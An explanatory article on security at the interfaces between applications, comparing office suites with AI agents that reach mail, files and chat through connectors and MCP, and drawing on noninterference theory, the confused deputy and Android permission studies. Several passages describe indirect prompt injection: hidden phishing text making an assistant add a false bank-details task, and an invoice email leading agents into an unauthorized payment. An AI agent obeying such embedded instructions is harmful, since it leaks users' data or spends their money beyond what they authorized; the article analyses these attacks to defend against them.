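# Security between applications: what software suites show about AI agents with access to many applications

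## Software suites, AI agents and the permissions they use

A software suite is a set of applications built to open, embed or control each other's files and functions. In Microsoft Office or Google Workspace, for example, a user can put a chart from a spreadsheet into a report, email the report and schedule a meeting about it in the calendar. People buy suites largely for this integration, but it has also caused security problems for decades. This is partly because data that is harmless in one application can do damage in another, and partly because the applications usually all act with the user's full permissions.

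An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. In the autumn of 2026, agents that work inside people's own mail, files and calendars became mass products. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September and opened them to ChatGPT's $20-a-month tier on 2 December, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. But The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal figures from some weeks after the launch that showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week.

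An agent with access to several accounts uses one person's authority to connect applications that different companies may have built without considering the others. The result looks much like a software suite. Engineers have spent years analyzing what goes wrong at the interfaces between a suite's applications. Does their analysis also work for agents?

### How applications in a suite share data

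An interface here is any point where one application, tool or agent passes data or requests to another. The simplest interface is a shared file. For example, a mail program saves an attachment and a spreadsheet program opens it, and the two programs need to agree only on the file format.

Embedded objects tie applications together more closely. A document can hold a piece of another application's data, such as a chart with the cells behind it, plus a record of which application handles that kind of data. When a reader double-clicks the chart, the spreadsheet program starts and takes over that part of the page. Microsoft Office does this through Object Linking and Embedding (OLE). With linking, the document stores only the location of another file and fetches current figures from there.

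A macro is a small program, saved inside a document or template, that the application can run. Office workers write macros to automate repetitive work. A file that arrives by email may therefore contain instructions for the computer as well as content for the reader. Automation interfaces let one program operate another. For example, a macro in a workbook can make the mail program compose a message, attach the workbook and send it, without anyone touching the mail program. Google's Apps Script can do similar work across Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

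An application on a desktop computer usually has many more permissions than its job requires. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows creates an access token when a user logs on. The token lists the user's identity, groups and privileges, and every process that runs on the user's behalf gets a copy. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's list of who may do what. This check establishes whether the user may open the file, but normally not why the program is trying to open it or whether the request began with the user, a macro, or an attachment from a stranger.

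Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for permission that a program may use simply because of who is running it, regardless of what request led to the action. Phone apps and browser tabs run with much less of it, and some desktop programs confine their riskier parts. But the designers of desktop suites had in mind one person working on her own files, who would find it tiresome to grant the word processor permission for every document.

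### An office worker, first by hand

Ruth is a hypothetical office worker who handles purchasing for a manufacturing firm. When a supplier emails her a revised price list, she opens the attachment, copies the new prices into the firm's budget workbook, updates a forecast document, checks her calendar for the time of Thursday's budget meeting and posts a two-line summary in the purchasing team's chat channel. An outside contractor also reads that channel, and the budget workbook has a second sheet that lists salaries.

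Ruth's data crosses several trust boundaries in this process, which are points where data or requests pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. The price list comes from a supplier that would like to charge more, and the summary goes to a channel that includes an outside contractor. In between, Ruth handles a sheet that neither the supplier nor the contractor should see.

Ruth's permissions don't stop her from posting the salaries in the chat. She may read the workbook and post in the channel, so she can copy from one to the other. She doesn't leak the salaries because she knows what a salary is, who the contractor is, and what her summary is for. Similarly, if a line in the price list read "please also forward your other suppliers' quotes", she would find it odd and carry on with her work. Much of the arrangement's security depends on her judgement, which no access list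 records.

### The same work through an agent

Suppose Ruth now connects an agent to all five applications and types one request asking it to put the supplier's new prices into the budget and tell the team before Thursday's meeting.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. In their account, the loop begins with an event, which may be a message from the user, a signal from another service or a scheduled time. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, then assembles the context, which is the text and other data the model uses to produce its next output. The context typically includes standing instructions, saved memories about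 the user, earlier conversation, descriptions of the available tools and the new request. If the model's output is a tool call, the runtime executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before producing another output. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a set number of steps.

The run for Ruth's request might go like this. The model searches the mail and opens the attachment to the supplier's message, which adds the message and the price list to its context. It reads the budget workbook and receives both sheets, since nobody told it to fetch only one. It writes the new prices, looks up the meeting and posts to the channel. By the time it composes the post, the context contains text from the supplier, the firm's salaries and a description of a tool that publishes to a channel with an outsider in it. Ruth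 may see little of this. Pirch and colleagues point out that what the user sees of the intermediate steps depends on the product and its settings, and that those steps can contain sensitive data not meant for display.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request, mediated by a model, that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or retrieve information. Opening the workbook therefore counts as much as posting to the channel, the last of these calls. For the salaries, the read seems to be part of the risk too, because the post can disclose them only if an earlier call has read them.

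### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Ruth's agent reaches her applications through connectors, which are links that give an agent tools for an outside service under permissions granted by a user or organisation. Setting one up can take a single click on a consent screen. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, a technology consultant's guide for small firms, Heaton (2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation to show that, by default, a user with a business account "can consent to allow an app to access their mailbox" without an administrator's involvement. Heaton also lists other routes, including saved passwords, long-lived access keys and running the agent on the user's laptop. An agent on the laptop has the same access as the user, as applications in a desktop suite do. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a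 password manager.

Connectors differ in how much of the user's authority they pass on. OpenAI, which calls its connectors apps, tells ChatGPT users to sign in with the account that already has access to the information they want. Users can then choose settings ranging from "Always ask" to, for some apps, "Allow all actions". These settings affect only when ChatGPT stops to ask the user. What ChatGPT can access depends on the app, the access granted at connection and any controls the employer has set. In its announcement of Muse, Meta (2026) said that users can limit access itself by choosing whether Muse may only read mail or may also send it, and that Muse checks with the user before it sends a message or buys anything.

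So a connector can be narrower than the token that every Windows program carries, and in that respect an agent may start from a better position than a desktop suite. But the limits apply to each service separately. Ruth can make the workbook read-only and require approval for chat posts, but she can't use either setting to specify the rule she cares about, which is that figures from the salary sheet must not appear in the channel.

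Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A service that supports MCP runs a server that lists its tools, giving each one's name, inputs and a description in ordinary language. The agent's software fetches the list and places the descriptions in the model's context. When the model produces a call in the right form, the software sends it to the server and returns the answer. In ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Interacts With Multiple Apps Inside Conversations* (2025), MCP provides access to "data sources, tools, and workflows in connected apps". Because the standard is shared, a developer can write a connector once and any compatible agent can use it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024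 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world. MCP specifies how software describes and calls a tool, but leaves the agent's software and the model to determine whether a particular call serves what the user wanted.

Connectors can also move data in directions a user might not expect. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from a connected app to inform its web searches, and that an app may receive relevant context from the conversation and from saved memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also describe automations that start without the user when something changes in a connected app, such as when a new Gmail message arrives. If Ruth sets one up for mail from suppliers, a supplier who emails her determines when the agent runs and supplies its opening text, though the run still has only the access she granted.

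### Instructions hidden in content

The best-known attack on agents, indirect prompt injection, works through the text they read. An attacker places instructions in an email, a web page or a shared document, and an agent that later reads the text follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker can carry it out without typing into the agent's own chat window.

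The weakness follows from the loop, because Ruth's request and the supplier's message reach the model as text in one context, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only material. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context. They argue that adding security guidance to an agent's standing instructions does not fix this, because the guidance is also text for the model to interpret, and later text can override it. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to the inbox being both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

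Criminals have already sent phishing emails containing text that the recipient can't see but an AI assistant can read. Heaton relays this from a report by the security company Malwarebytes, based on research by Barracuda, another security company. In one example, the hidden text was meant to make an assistant add a false urgent task to its summary of the email, telling the reader to change a supplier's bank details. The attack depends on the assistant failing to keep the sender's words separate from its own summary, which the reader has reason to trust. The example does not show how often assistants complied.

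### Flaws inside a component and failures between components

If a programming error in Ruth's spreadsheet program lets a malformed file take control of it, the fault lies in one component, and its maker can fix it with an update without changing the rest of the suite. Failures can also occur between components. Suppose Ruth pastes a chart into her forecast as an embedded object and mails the document to the supplier. The document may carry the entire workbook, including salaries, even though the spreadsheet program, word processor and mail program all worked as designed. None of their makers has an error to correct.

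Something similar happened with an agent in October 2026. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report each month to a private group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". Heaton recounts that on its first monthly run the agent posted the report, with his balance, savings and largest expenses, to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service. The leak happened without an attacker, because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents and all his agents shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) likewise traced the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

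The bank connection stayed read-only throughout, and the account that posted the Slack message was allowed to post. The agent did malfunction by confusing two similar names, and one can fairly object that a better model would not have, so this is a less clear example than the embedded workbook. But the mistake could expose a bank balance only because a connection made for one agent was open to another, and because "read-only" restricted what the agent could do to the accounts but not where the figures could be sent.

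Researchers who apply older security ideas to agents think many of them still work. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else. They conclude that well-established techniques can mitigate many of the weaknesses they found, but that some of what agents do remains insecure by design. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the principles they apply is new, including those for the confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. They see the combination as new, above all because the planner's choices are probabilistic and can be influenced by untrusted content. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied can install "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a task. Unlike a macro, which follows the steps its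 author wrote, the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context.

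## Why secure components can form an insecure system

Ruth's rule about keeping salary figures out of the chat channel concerns the route that data takes. We can draw her five applications as dots, with an arrow wherever data may pass directly from one to another. Her firm allows data to pass from mail to documents, so that staff can save what suppliers send, and from documents to chat, so that the team can discuss drafts. A supplier's text can therefore follow the two arrows from mail to chat, although nobody approved that transfer.

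Five applications allow 20 one-way connections, since each can send data to four others. They also allow 60 chains of three different applications (5 × 4 × 3) and another 240 chains of four or five. An administrator can review all 20 connections without considering any of these chains. With ten applications, there are 90 connections and 720 chains of three. Most chains are harmless or never occur. But whoever approved the connection from documents to chat was probably thinking of what the documents contained at the time, even if the approval arguably covered anything a document might later contain. Someone else may have connected mail to documents a year later, allowing the contents of mail to reach chat.

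The US military met the same difficulty when it began to grade computers by how well they kept classified data apart. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, calls this the cascade problem. A computer graded B3 could generally handle Unclassified, Confidential and Secret data, or else Confidential, Secret and Top Secret data, but no computer was permitted to handle both Unclassified and Top Secret. However, an engineer could connect one B3 machine of each kind at the Secret level. Each machine stayed within its limit, but together they formed a path from Top Secret to Unclassified.

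### Noninterference

As Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, point out, access control doesn't capture what happens to information after someone has read it.

One older scheme, the Bell-LaPadula model, does control paths by controlling arrows. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) summarizes it. Every program and file has a security level. An ordinary program may read only from its own level or below, and write only to its own level or above. Every arrow then points upward or stays level, so no chain of arrows can lead down. But some programs have to work at several levels. A file server, for example, must read and write files at all of them. The model exempts such programs as "trusted processes" and gives no standard rules for their behaviour. Ruth's agent would need the same exemption, because it reads the salary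 sheet and also writes to a channel that the contractor reads.

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a standard, noninterference, in 1982. It divides a system's inputs into secret and public ones, and considers an observer with low privileges who sees only the public outputs. Run the system on any sequence of inputs and note what the observer sees. Then delete the secret inputs from the sequence and run the system again from the same starting state. The system satisfies noninterference if the observer sees exactly the same outputs both times, whatever the sequence. If view(I) stands for the public outputs that follow from an input sequence I, and purge(I) for the same sequence without its secret inputs, the condition is:

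view(I) = view(purge(I)) for every I

A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that stores one secret bit and one public bit. Heidi, who has high privileges, and Lucy, who doesn't, give commands that flip bits or leave them alone. If every command acts on both bits, Lucy sees the public bit go 1, 0, 1 in one run, but sees only a 0 when Heidi's commands are deleted, so Heidi interferes with her. If Heidi's commands act only on the secret bit and Lucy's only on the public one, Lucy sees a single 0 with or without Heidi's commands.

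For Ruth, noninterference would mean that the contractor sees the same posts whatever the salary sheet contains. This is stricter than a ban on copying the figures, because it would also forbid a post saying that the budget leaves no room for new hires, if that depends on the salaries. Offices often want to share such conclusions, so a firm that adopted noninterference would need approved exceptions.

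### Two secure systems that leak together

Goguen and Meseguer's definition works only when the inputs completely determine the outputs. Timing and chance also affect the outputs of many real systems, so researchers devised looser versions based on what the observer can rule out. One of them, deducibility security, requires that whatever the observer sees be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

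*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each satisfy a generalized form of noninterference, yet the system formed by connecting them may not. Engineers therefore can't check each component for such a property and then assume that the combined system has it. Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, give a small example using deducibility security.

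System A receives and sends secret messages. At an unpredictable moment it sends a public "stop" signal, then publishes the word "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. Someone who watches only A learns nothing about the secret inputs. Either word is possible whatever came in, because A might or might not have sent one more secret message before it stopped. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

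When the two systems are connected, each one's secret outputs become secret inputs to the other, and A's stop signal goes to B. A message between them increases both counts by one, while a secret message from outside increases only one count.

| Secret messages from outside | Messages between A and B | A's count | B's count | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | even, even |
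| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | odd, odd |
| One, into A | 2 | 3 | 2 | odd, even |
| One, into A | 3 | 4 | 3 | even, odd |

If the two words differ, the observer knows that at least one secret message has come in from outside. Neither system leaked this on its own, because the unknown number of messages it sent hid the number it received. Once the systems are connected, both counts include the messages they exchange, so comparing the words cancels those messages out.

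Parity counters are contrived and this leak is tiny, but McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, calculated how much a malicious program could leak in McCullough's own, rather similar example. If each component, when alone, prints "nothing to cancel" half the time whatever the program does, neither leaks anything by itself. When the components are joined, both print the message together a quarter of the time if the program blocks all secret inputs, and never if it floods the system with them. By switching between blocking and flooding, the program can send the observer about 0.17 bits per use, or one bit in roughly six uses.

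### Restrictiveness

A stronger property does still hold when components are joined. McCullough (1990) called it restrictiveness in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. The definition treats a system as a machine with internal states, and two states are equivalent if they differ only in secret information. The machine must accept any input at any time. If it starts from equivalent states and receives inputs that look the same to the observer, it must be able to reach equivalent states. If it can produce some output from one state, it must be able to produce output that looks the same to the observer from any equivalent state, and the resulting states must also be equivalent.

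A secret input therefore can't change anything that matters to the observer, even briefly. System B fails this test. If a secret message arrives just before the stop signal, B publishes a different word than it would have without that message, and has had no chance to send another message to mask the change.

Joining two restrictive components produces a restrictive machine, and the proof is short. Each state of the joined machine is a pair, with one state from each component. If two pairs are equivalent, an input from outside keeps their corresponding states equivalent, because each component is restrictive. If a component produces an output from its state in one pair, it can produce a matching output from its equivalent state in the other pair. The other component then receives inputs that look the same to the observer, so its states stay equivalent too.

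Engineers can even include components they don't trust. Brackin and colleagues point out that a program is automatically restrictive if it is confined to one level, receives only from that level or below, and sends only to that level or above. A malicious program confined this way can't leak information to a lower level, so only the components that handle several levels need to be proved restrictive.

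An example from UC Davis shows what can happen when programs are not required to accept any input at any time. Louie and Dewey are public programs, each with its own buffer that holds one message. Each puts a message into its buffer, waits for room to add a second, and then writes to a public output. Louie writes a 0 and Dewey writes a 1. A third program, Hughie, reads a secret bit and writes nothing. If the bit is 0, Hughie takes a message from Louie's buffer, so Louie can add its second message and write a 0 while Dewey is still waiting. If the bit is 1, Hughie takes a message from Dewey's buffer instead and Dewey writes a 1, so the public output always matches the secret bit.

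Each program satisfies noninterference by itself, but together they copy the secret to the public output, even though the only program that reads the secret cannot write anything. Restrictiveness rules out this arrangement because it requires every component to accept input at all times, and a full buffer that makes its sender wait does not.

### Why feedback causes the trouble

McCullough's counterexample didn't show which part of the connection caused the failure, so McLean analysed three ways of joining two systems. In a product, the systems run side by side and exchange nothing. In a cascade, the first system's outputs become the second system's inputs. With feedback, the second system also sends some of its outputs back to the first. If both systems satisfy generalized noninterference, so does their product or cascade, but whether they still satisfy it when joined with feedback depends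 on the details of the systems. McLean concluded that feedback caused the failure.

A system with these properties keeps a secret from an observer because some other run, with a different secret, would have looked the same. Feedback between components reduces the number of possible runs, because each run of the joined system combines one run of each component, and each of these must supply exactly the inputs the other needs from beginning to end. The joined system may therefore lack the alternative run that would have hidden the secret.

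Anderson's *Multilevel Security* gives a very small example. An encryption device combines two secret inputs with a random key and publishes the result, which reveals nothing to anyone without the key. It also sends a copy of the key to a secret output. If someone connects that output back to one of the secret inputs, the key cancels out and the other secret input appears in the published result.

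Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. Anderson's chapter remarks that feedback is everywhere in practice, but Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a method of joining systems that preserves the property when there is feedback. Secure composition is therefore still possible with feedback, but someone has to examine the connection as well as the components.

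Properties that survive feedback also have drawbacks. McLean proposed separability, a simpler alternative to restrictiveness that requires every possible secret history of a system to be compatible with every possible public history. Separability survives product, cascade and feedback, but it applies only where public events can't affect secret ones. A spreadsheet that satisfied separability couldn't add a supplier's published price to a confidential forecast, which is much of what Ruth uses hers for.

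### The property that practical tools enforce

*Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014) studies progress-insensitive noninterference, the property that JSFlow, Jif, Paragon and several other tools enforce when they check code for leaks. The property forbids leaks from secret inputs to public outputs, except that a secret may affect whether the program produces any more public output. This exception makes programs with loops easier to check.

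Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved that this property can be lost when two programs run in parallel and each keeps getting its turn. Suppose one program publishes a 0 if a secret number is even and otherwise hangs, while another publishes a 1 if the number is odd and otherwise hangs. Each program has the property on its own, because the observer sees either the usual output or nothing, and the property makes an exception for silence. When both run on the same number, one of them always publishes, and its output shows the observer whether the number is even or odd.

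A stricter property, progress-sensitive noninterference, also forbids programs from leaking information through whether they make progress. It generally still holds when programs that satisfy it are composed in parallel, but it can fail if an engineer connects a program's output directly to its own input. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's basic method of joining programs avoids this problem by sending each output to every component except the one that produced it.

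The more convenient security property is also the more popular one. As a result, a firm could check every component with a respected tool, find no problems, and still have no guarantee that the combined system is secure.

### How far the theorems apply to suites and agents

All these results start from components with a precise specification and a proven property, and nobody has shown that an office application or a language model meets that condition. Secure Computing Corporation's *DTOS Composability Study* (1997), which dealt with more ordinary correctness properties, gives an idea of the work involved. It takes nearly 150 pages to specify and partially analyze an example made up of an operating system kernel, a security server and a cryptographic subsystem, and an office suite is far larger. Outsiders may also lack the necessary information, because vendors are often unwilling to reveal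 details about their products, as Mantel notes in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002).

Testing is a poor substitute for proof here. Mantel explains that information-flow properties depend on the whole set of a system's possible runs, so general theories of composition for properties of single runs don't apply to them. If Ruth's agent posts a salary, the salary will appear in the log. But even if no salary appears, the agent might have written a different post if the salaries had been different.

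These definitions fit language models awkwardly. A model's output is supposed to depend on its context, so if the context includes the salaries, strict noninterference holds only if they make no difference to the post. The looser definitions may allow leaks. A model that picks its words partly at random has some small chance of producing almost any text, so an observer can hardly ever rule out a secret with certainty. An agent that posted the true salaries 99 times in 100 and random figures otherwise might pass. Definitions based on probability would catch this, but they are more complicated to use.

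The theorems therefore don't prove that Ruth made her applications insecure by connecting them, but they do undermine the argument that a system must be secure because someone has checked every component. CPS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a description of a research project, reports that attacks exploiting interactions between components have appeared in practice, in web browsers, network protocols and application software.

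The work on feedback also seems relevant to agents, because the result of one tool call can affect the next, perhaps to the same tool. Even if every tool satisfied noninterference, Zakinthinos and Lee's theorem about systems without feedback wouldn't cover the agent. In a cascade, data would pass through each tool once and never return.

If Ruth lets the agent read from and write to each of her five applications, she grants ten permissions. Together they create all 20 arrows in the drawing, because data can move from any application to any other through the agent's context. Data can then follow any of the 60 chains within a single run. If Ruth doesn't judge each step herself, a rule about paths must be enforced another way, such as with labels that follow the data.

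### Feature interaction

Software engineers informally call the wider problem "feature interaction": features that work as intended separately produce behaviour together that nobody intended. The term comes from telephone engineering. If a woman blocks calls from her phone to a number, and a friend forwards his calls to that number, the network may connect her to it when she rings him. The blocking feature checks only the number she dialled, and the forwarding feature does what the friend asked, so neither checks the call's whole route.

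An office suite can produce the same pattern. One team sets up a mail rule that saves suppliers' attachments to a shared folder. Another turns on a chat feature that posts a preview of every new file in the folder. A confidential quote from one supplier then appears in a channel that an outside contractor reads. Feedback loops can also arise, for example when two people's automatic replies keep triggering each other.

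Many failures caused by feature interactions have nothing to do with secrecy. Anderson's *Multilevel Security* mentions feature interactions among the practical problems that make secure composition harder than the theory suggests, and gives the example of one system producing data so fast that it overwhelms another. An engineer has no theorem for predicting when features will interact badly, but she can look for interactions without a formal specification by listing the features and trying them in combination.

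Testing every pair of features works best when there are few features and each has a fixed trigger and a fixed effect, like the mail rule. It can still miss a fault that needs three features. The engineer can list an agent's tools, but the model chooses their order and what to pass between them while it works.

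## Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

Data could move along the chains of connections between Ruth's applications, but each step also needs permission. A confused deputy uses its own permission to take a step for someone who lacks that permission. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines a deputy as a program that must manage authority from more than one source.

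### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with some inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's engineers later made the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and write them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler special permission to write to that directory, which also held Tymshare's billing records.

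One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write in that directory, which it did. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis works as an argument in four steps:

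1. The compiler had authority from two sources. The customer lent it his own permissions by running it, and Tymshare had given it permission to write in its directory.
2. The customer's request named a file, but a name carries no permission. He could type the name of a file that he had no right to change.
3. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it meant to use for a particular file, and the operating system accepted either.
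4. The customer could therefore use Tymshare's permission to overwrite a file that his own permissions didn't cover.

Hardy considers several rules the compiler could have used to check the output file's name, and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in its own directory, but that directory's name didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code, and some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice the problem then, an engineer would have had to re-examine every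 situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

A better check would test whether the customer could write to the file. Tymshare let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, so opening the billing file with the customer's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. Hardy's reply is weaker here than it is for names, because this check works if programmers select the right authority every time. He complains that the system became steadily more complicated. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

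### A reference that carries permission

An access list is a file's list of who may do what, such as the one Windows checks. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it.

In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply one for the output file. The compiler would use the first for statistics and the second for debugging. The customer might know the billing file's name, but he couldn't pass the compiler a capability for it because he wouldn't have one.

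Computer scientists have often treated access lists and capabilities as two ways to store the same information. In a table of permissions with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a user's set of capabilities is a row. Miller and colleagues object that the table leaves out how a program refers to a file. With access lists, the name and the permission reach the system separately, so one person can supply the name while another supplies the permission. They compare this ambient authority to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Capabilities are more like separate keys. A program can keep track of what each key is for, but it can still be confused if it tries every key until one works.

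Capabilities don't make every deputy safe. In the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that a programmer can easily write one by storing the deputy's own capabilities in a table and letting a client choose among them. Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, added that a deputy is safe from this attack if it identifies resources only through capabilities, but that many normal deputies don't meet this severe restriction.

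### Why access lists lose track of the requester

Tyler Close argues more generally in *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009) that access lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the system loses information it needs as messages pass from one party to the next. At Tymshare, for example, the check on the billing file covered the compiler but not the customer who made the request.

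Close (2010) gave a three-party example on a mailing list for web standards. Suppose a program keeps its files with an outside storage service. To copy a file, it reads from one web address and writes the contents to another. A dishonest service can give the program the address of a private document that the program may read but the service may not. The program then copies the document to the service. The document's access list correctly allows the program to read it, but doesn't show that the service chose which document to copy.

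Cross-site request forgery, a web attack, works in much the same way. A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, and the browser automatically attaches the visitor's credentials.

The strength of Close's conclusion depends on what counts as an access list. A system could record everyone who influenced a request and check each person's permissions, but it would then be using information that ordinary access lists don't contain. Close's remedy for browsers was to stop them from attaching credentials automatically. Close (2009) conceded that poor application design could undo this remedy, for example if a program attached a permission to delete whatever a request named.

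### Permission re-delegation on Android

Android gives each application its own permissions, so a barcode scanner may have access to the camera while a game doesn't. But applications can also send each other requests. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studies cases where an application with a permission performs a task for one without it.

The study covered 872 applications: the 16 core system applications in Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free applications and the 100 most popular paid ones. It counted an application as at risk if it had permission for something sensitive and a component that other applications could call without any permission, usually in the background. By this measure, 320 applications (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 system applications.

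An application can have both features without letting a caller misuse its permissions, so the researchers wrote a tool to find actual vulnerabilities. It traced paths through the at-risk system applications' code, from the public components to functions that require permission. The researchers then built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five applications. In the Settings application, for example, the on-screen buttons sent messages to a component that turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off, but the component accepted the same messages from any application. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities the tool found. The tool probably missed others, because it couldn't follow some kinds of code.

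The study also gives reason to doubt that deputies will check their callers' permissions. Among 50 randomly selected applications with public components, only one did so to protect a component of the kind the researchers were studying. Felt and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to add these checks, since the harm from omitting them doesn't affect the deputy itself. They also doubt that capabilities would be enough, because a poorly written deputy could use its own capabilities when it should use the requester's.

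Their alternative, IPC Inspection, makes the operating system responsible. When one application sends a request to another, the recipient keeps only the permissions that both of them have:

deputy's new permissions = deputy's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

If an application without location permission contacts Settings, the copy of Settings that handles the request loses that permission. This stopped all the attacks in the study, but it would have caused problems for some legitimate applications. Beer Cloud, which helped people find bars that served a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner to identify bottles. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would have needed camera permission itself, although it never operated the camera.

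The researchers made an exception for replies. An application that requests information keeps its permissions when the answer arrives, because many useful applications would otherwise stop working. The researchers acknowledged that a malicious answer could still lead a privileged application to do something harmful, but considered this uncommon.

### Whether an agent is a confused deputy

Malicious replies are a central problem for an agent. When Ruth's agent opens the price list, the supplier's text arrives as the result of the agent's own tool call. IPC Inspection's exception would let the agent keep all its permissions after reading that text. Without the exception, the agent would keep only the permissions that Ruth and the supplier both have, so it couldn't update the budget.

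Surapani and colleagues describe how such a reply could cause a payment. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify which program called it, but can't detect that text in an email led the first agent to exceed what the user had authorized. This closely resembles Hardy's case, except that the attacker's request is part of a document instead of an explicit command, and the authority passes through several people and programs.

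Researchers disagree about which failures the term covers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permissions to reach something its authenticated user can't. For example, an employee might ask a company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent might use its administrative access to the personnel database to retrieve them. Hardy's compiler misused its access to the billing file in the same way. But Ruth's agent has no permissions that Ruth lacks, so by this definition it can't be her confused deputy, even if it follows a supplier's instructions.

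*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include any agent manipulated through injected content into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. In Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), another mailing-list discussion, Alan Karp says more simply that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." If the agent sends Ruth's files to an email address named in the supplier's text, it is a confused deputy by either definition, because it uses Ruth's permission but the supplier chose the recipient.

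### When the agent chooses the file

Capabilities solve Hardy's problem because the customer chooses the output file and must have permission for it. Ruth, however, asked the agent to put the new prices into "the budget" and tell "the team". She didn't say which file or channel she meant, so the agent has to find them. If it has capabilities for every workbook and channel she uses, it must choose among them after reading the supplier's text. This resembles Leslie's table of capabilities, except that the supplier can influence the choice without making it directly.

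Ruth could select the workbook and channel herself and give the agent capabilities only for those. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, proposes that the agent request narrow capabilities for each task. An agent summarizing quarterly reports might receive permission to read one folder for a few minutes. If a report contained instructions to delete files and the agent tried to follow them, the server would refuse. But the agent writes these requests itself, so a deceived agent could request more than the task needs. In Semgrep's design, the server grants only what its policy also allows, so the protection depends on that policy.

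An agent with the right capabilities can still be influenced to write the wrong data. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* defines a program as free from confused deputy attacks if, for every file the attacker wants to change, the attacker either has no influence on its final contents or could write those contents there directly. Capabilities stop an attacker from passing the deputy a reference to a file the attacker can't write to, but they don't stop the attacker from influencing what the deputy writes to a file for which it already has a capability. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are sufficient if the deputy starts with no such references, but they concede that this rules out almost all practical programs.

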